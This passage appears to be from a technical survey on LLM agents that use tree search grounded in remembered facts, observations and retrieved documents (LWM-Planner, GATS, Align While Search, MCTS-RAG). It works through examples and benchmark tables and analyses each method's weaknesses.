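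*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports a similar failure on research mathematics. Its developers gave Aristotle two papers to turn into Lean proofs. After 40 hours on the first, Aristotle had written 751 lines but left gaps at the two deepest parts of the argument. After 24 hours on the second, it had not proved the only theorem. The LeanMarathon system completed both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. This comparison comes from a competitor and tested Aristotle at only one point in its development. An earlier version of LeanMarathon had also stalled on the first paper, with 26 gaps. Lean marked every gap, so nobody could mistake the drafts for finished proofs, but filling the gaps took a better way of choosing what to try.

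## Tying search to observed and retrieved facts

A proof checker can reject any false step because the rules of logic are complete. Nobody has complete rules for an unfamiliar house, a shopping site or a question about films. In these settings, a search can check only some of its steps against evidence, such as what the agent has already seen or what a document contains.

### Facts from earlier attempts

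*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) describes LWM-Planner, an agent that writes down short facts from each attempt at a task and uses them in later attempts. One of its tests is a version of Frozen Lake without slipping. The agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid from one corner to the opposite one and sees only the square it is on. One path is always safe, and every other square has a 90 percent chance of being a hole. The agent earns one point for reaching the goal. If it falls into a hole, it loses one point and the attempt ends.

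1. **Extraction.** After each attempt, a language model reads the record and writes down new facts. In the first attempt the agent moved down and fell, which gave the fact "(1,0) is a hole".
2. **Filtering.** The program replays the attempt and has the language model predict each step with the new fact in its prompt. It keeps the fact only if the prediction error falls. It also drops facts that the next attempt contradicts.
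3. **Lookahead.** In the next attempt, the language model proposes up to four actions, predicts the result of each, and repeats this to a depth of three. It then estimates the value of the states at the end. Its prompt contains the facts for all three jobs, so it now predicts a fall for moving down from the start.

This is a plain depth-limited search, not MCTS. Searching a full tree takes 21 calls for proposals, 84 for predictions and 64 for values before each real move, though the program reuses earlier answers when a call repeats.

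The agent fell into a different hole in each of its first four attempts and reached the goal in the fifth. The ReAct agent, which alternates reasoning with actions and keeps no memory between attempts, kept falling into the same holes and never reached the goal in 83 attempts. Reflexion, which stores advice rather than facts, reached the goal but later fell into a hole that one of its lessons covered.

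The table gives total reward over 300 moves. CrafterMini is a small game of gathering materials and making tools, and the ALFWorld column averages three household tasks. Retrieval-Augmented Planning looks up whole past attempts and is unrelated to Hao and colleagues' RAP.

| Method | Frozen Lake | CrafterMini | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| LWM-Planner (facts and lookahead) | 31.8 | 150.3 | 21.2 |
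| Facts without lookahead | 20.2 | 149.7 | 10.3 |
| ReAct | −265.2 | 92.0 | 12.6 |
| Reflexion | −61.1 | 87.2 | 11.1 |
| Tree of Thoughts | −56.2 | 51.4 | 3.0 |
| Retrieval-Augmented Planning | −83.3 | 0.8 | 12.5 |

Most of the improvement in the first two games came from the facts. Lookahead added nothing in CrafterMini, and its gain in Frozen Lake is within the margin of error. It helped more in ALFWorld, where LWM-Planner averaged 10.4 points per task over all 134 tasks, against 8.5 for facts alone, but used about eleven times as many tokens. It also solved fewer of the tasks at least once (91.8 percent, against 98.5 percent for facts alone and 100 percent for ReAct).

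When Tree of Thoughts searched without facts in Frozen Lake, raising its depth from one to five used almost ten times as many tokens per move and hardly changed its score. A wider tree could lower the score even with facts. In CrafterMini, LWM-Planner scored 334 with two actions per step and 119 with four, though both figures come from only a few runs.

To check the quality of the facts, Holt and colleagues tested a filter with planted statements about a square where the agent had fallen. It accepted "(0,2) is a hole" and rejected claims that the square was safe or was the goal. However, LWM-Planner itself uses a less strict filter, which they describe as "model-internal rather than ground truth".

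In the paper's own example, facts entered the memory without evidence. After an attempt in which the agent walked the safe path, the memory recorded holes on three squares the agent had never visited. The filter should have rejected these entries, since they change no prediction about the squares the agent crossed. All three were correct, but 90 percent of the squares off the path were holes, so guessing "hole" for any of them would usually be right. On a lake with fewer holes, the same guessing would mark safe squares as holes, and the agent would then avoid the squares it needed to visit to correct the mistake.

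### GATS: rules first, then counts, then a guess

LWM-Planner still leaves every prediction to a language model. Williams and Nowicki (2026), in *GATS*, make the language model the last resort. Their planner consults three sources in order and attaches a confidence *p* to the answer:

- **Written rules** list what an action requires and what it changes. If the requirements hold, *p* is 1.
- **Counts** come from logs of past runs. The program predicts the action's most frequent effect, and *p* is the number of recorded uses divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1.
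- **A language model** predicts the effect of anything else. Here *p* is always 0.5, and the program stores the answer for reuse.

The search then scores the predicted state *s′* as

v = p · V(s′) − λ(1 − p)

V(s′) is 10 / (d + 1), where *d* is the predicted number of steps from s′ to the goal. If the goal can't be reached from s′, V(s′) is 0. The constant λ sets the penalty for uncertainty.

In one of the test tasks, the program has to gather a resource, use it, gather a second one, process it and finish. Suppose it has just gathered the first resource. Using it is a known action with a written rule, so *p* is 1. Three more actions would then reach the goal, making four in total and giving a score of 10/4 = 2.5. Wasting the resource scores 1.67. The task description calls wasting it a dead end, but under the printed rules the program can gather the resource again.

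The search could also consider a novel action, "outsource", that has no rule and no record. The language model predicts that it finishes the job immediately, so V is 10. With λ at 1, the score is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5, and the search ranks it above the known action. If the prediction is false, the search has ranked a fabricated state above a route whose outcome is certain. λ would have to be above 5 to prevent this.

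The 0.5 that GATS assigns to the language model's predictions is a fixed setting, not a measured probability that they are right. GATS would assign the same confidence to DeepMind's board-game model, which predicted chess positions almost perfectly, and to the general models that Chae and colleagues tested, which could barely pick out the next web page. A fixed number also can't be used to rank two of the language model's predictions by reliability, which is the purpose of the uncertainty estimates in Epistemic MCTS.

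Basing confidence on the number of recorded uses also causes problems. An action that had the same result in all three of its recorded uses gets a confidence of 0.3, which is lower than the confidence given to a language model's guess. The formula also ignores conflicting results, so if pushing a door opened it six times out of ten, the program predicts with a confidence of 1 that it will open. And because the program counts uses of an action across all states, ten pushes on a kitchen door give it full confidence in its prediction about pushing a bank vault door.

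On 100 artificial planning tasks, GATS succeeded every time with a budget of ten evaluations per step, compared with 92 percent for LATS and 64 percent for ReAct. These results don't test the fixed confidence, because the written rules covered every action and the search never consulted the language model. GATS also solved every task when the rules were replaced with counts from runs on the same kind of task. Williams and Nowicki acknowledge that the comparison favors GATS, since LATS had to infer effects that GATS could look up. A greedy program with full information also solved every task, so good rules may matter more here than the tree does. For open-ended settings, Williams and Nowicki project that the language model would handle about 10 percent of predictions.

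### Going to look

When the agent can move around safely, it can replace a guess with an observation. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Align While Search*, apply this to finding objects in a house. To show why an agent needs to respond to what it sees, they trained agents on expert searches and put them in similar rooms with the objects in different places. In 84.5 percent of the searches, the agents searched places in the order they had learned in training.

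AWS stores its beliefs as a few sentences about the household, such as "mugs often appear near the sink", and a probability for each place where the object might be. At each step, the language model predicts what the agent would see at a few likely places, and the program calculates how much each predicted observation would narrow down the possibilities. The agent goes to the best place, looks, and updates its beliefs from what it actually sees.

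AWS therefore still uses imagined observations to choose where the agent goes. It discards them afterwards, so a false one can waste a trip but doesn't become the starting point for the next prediction. Unlike LATS, AWS also never requires the agent to undo an action. When LATS was run in these environments with a language model's predictions in place of real observations, it almost never succeeded.

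The program measures the narrowing as information gain:

IG(a) = expected value of [ H(belief now) − H(belief after a) ]

H is the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one place is certain. Suppose the mug is in the drawer with probability 0.9 and on the shelf with probability 0.1. Looking in either place would show where the mug is, so both have the same information gain, about 0.47 bits, even though the drawer is nine times as likely to contain it. Information gain is therefore a good reason to look somewhere only if the agent also takes into account what it is likely to find there.

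The experiments do not settle whether information gain helps. In one ALFWorld test, AWS succeeded in 81.3 percent of tasks at its default setting and in 84.3 percent when the score ignored information gain and used only how well predictions matched observations. The difference is four tasks, too few to support a firm conclusion. Real observations may contribute more to AWS's success than the formula for choosing them.

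AWS assumes that nothing moves during a search. If someone takes the mug out of a drawer the agent hasn't opened yet, the agent's belief becomes wrong without warning.

### Retrieved documents

For questions about the wider world, the evidence usually comes from documents. *KNOT-MCTS* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses web pages to steer a language model as it writes. It runs a Google search on the question, cuts the top pages into snippets and puts the ten most relevant into the prompt. MCTS then builds the answer token by token. Each simulation completes a sentence, and the reward is that sentence's similarity in meaning to the snippets and the question.

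The test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. GPT-2, an early language model, got 18.7 percent right on its own, 20.4 percent with the snippets, and 23.4 percent with both the snippets and the search. Across five small models, adding the search to the snippets raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points, which still left it low.

Similarity to retrieved text is a weak test of truth. "Napoleon was unusually short" and "Napoleon was not unusually short" have nearly the same words, and a similarity score may barely separate them. The search could then reward a myth for resembling a page that debunks it. Wu and colleagues also found that irrelevant or inaccurate snippets led to wrong answers.

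*MCTS-RAG* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search to decide when to retrieve documents. At each node, the language model can answer, reason a step further, split the question into parts, retrieve documents before the next step, split and retrieve together, or summarise. To retrieve, it writes a query, runs it, judges whether the results are relevant and consistent, and adds a summary to the reasoning. The table shows accuracy with Llama 3.1-8B on questions that need several web sources (ComplexWebQA), graduate science questions (GPQA) and fact-checking (FoolMeTwice).

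| Method | ComplexWebQA | GPQA | FoolMeTwice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 27.7% | 28.7% | 56.5% |
| One retrieval, no search | 35.6% | 31.7% | 51.5% |
| Tree search, no retrieval | 37.6% | 28.7% | 56.4% |
| Search-O1 (retrieval, no tree) | 44.6% | 58.8% | 62.9% |
| MCTS-RAG | 67.3% | 74.3% | 74.3% |

The combination did much better than either part alone. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, switching off both retrieval actions lowered accuracy from 53.2 to 32.3 percent on GPQA, but only from 56.7 to 55.5 percent on ComplexWebQA. These figures need some caution because the full system with the same model scored 64.6 percent on GPQA in the main test, not 53.2.

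Increasing the number of simulations from 4 to 16 raised Qwen's accuracy from 64.6 to 84.3 percent on GPQA and by smaller amounts on the other two sets. Sixteen simulations still produce a very small tree, so these results don't rule out a decline with more simulations.

Many related systems also build evidence into the search. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei et al., 2025) lists several that use agreement with retrieved evidence as a reward. It also includes FREESON, in which the language model uses MCTS to move through the document collection directly, without a separate search engine.

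### A passage that contradicts a branch

Hu and colleagues use the example of a question about which novel inspired the film that won Best Picture in 1994. Suppose a tree contains these three branches:

| Branch | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| A, from memory | *The Shawshank Redemption* won | It comes from a novella by Stephen King |
| B, with retrieval | *Forrest Gump* won the award for films of 1994 | It comes from a novel by Winston Groom |
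| C, with retrieval | *Schindler's List* won at the ceremony held in 1994 | It comes from a novel by Thomas Keneally |

The program retrieves a list of winners, which contradicts the first step of branch A. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes a scorer for this situation that labels each statement in a path "Supported" or "Not Supported" by the retrieved evidence. Branch A gets one of each label, because King did write the novella. If the score were the share of supported statements, branch A would score 50% even though its answer is wrong.

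MCTS-RAG handles this better because it multiplies the rewards along a path. With a reward of 0.9 for a supported step and 0.1 for an unsupported one, A gets 0.09, while B and C get 0.81 each. It then adds the rewards of all paths with the same answer. If two paths end in Groom's novel and one in each of the others, Groom's gets 64 percent of the total, Keneally's 32 percent and King's 4 percent.

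The evidence rules out the false branch but not B or C, because every statement in both is true. They differ over whether "in 1994" refers to the films or to the ceremony, and a list of winners can't show which one the person asking meant. The search selects Groom's novel, the answer that Hu and colleagues intend, only because it happened to reach that answer twice.

The label can also be wrong, since another language model usually assigns it. *The Shawshank Redemption* was nominated for Best Picture but didn't win. A model might misread a passage about the nomination as support for a win, and the search would then keep branch A. Lean cannot make this mistake, because it computes whether a step follows rather than interpreting a passage.

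If the first retrieved page names the wrong film as the winner, the next query asks about the novel that film was based on, and the search finds accurate documents about the wrong book. Hu and colleagues found this pattern among MCTS-RAG's failures and call it amplification. It resembles the way RAP's later predictions build on a wrong arrangement of blocks, except that in MCTS-RAG each later step can be supported by good evidence.

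A search can also follow a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. One link might connect the film *Forrest Gump* to the novel it came from. Wei and colleagues cite several systems that search such databases. If every action has to follow a stored link, the language model can't invent one. This is a stronger check than giving it a passage to read. But the check doesn't catch false links in the database, and a missing link may only mean that nobody has recorded the fact.

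### Old facts and untried actions

A recorded fact may no longer be true when the search uses it, for example because a shop has sold its last kettle or someone has locked a door. Holt and colleagues list continued trust in an outdated fact among their planner's typical failures. They also warn that shortening the memory may delete a rarely needed but essential fact. Checking a fact against the next attempt helps only if that attempt happens to test it.

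Written facts also have the same coverage problem as training data, since a record of past actions can't confirm a prediction about an untried one. LWM-Planner's filter has this limit because it tests facts by replaying the moves of the last attempt. A true fact about a different move doesn't change the error, so the filter rejects it just as it would an irrelevant fact.

Documents can cover more situations than one agent's memory because they often contain general rules. Suppose a shop's help page has a rule that customers can cancel an order within an hour. This is evidence that the cancel button will work after ten minutes. The rule does not specify what happens if half the order has already shipped, so the search needs a model to predict that.

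Pressing the button would show the agent only what that button does. The agent would not learn what contacting the seller would have achieved, and may not be able to restore the order and find out if the cancellation goes through.
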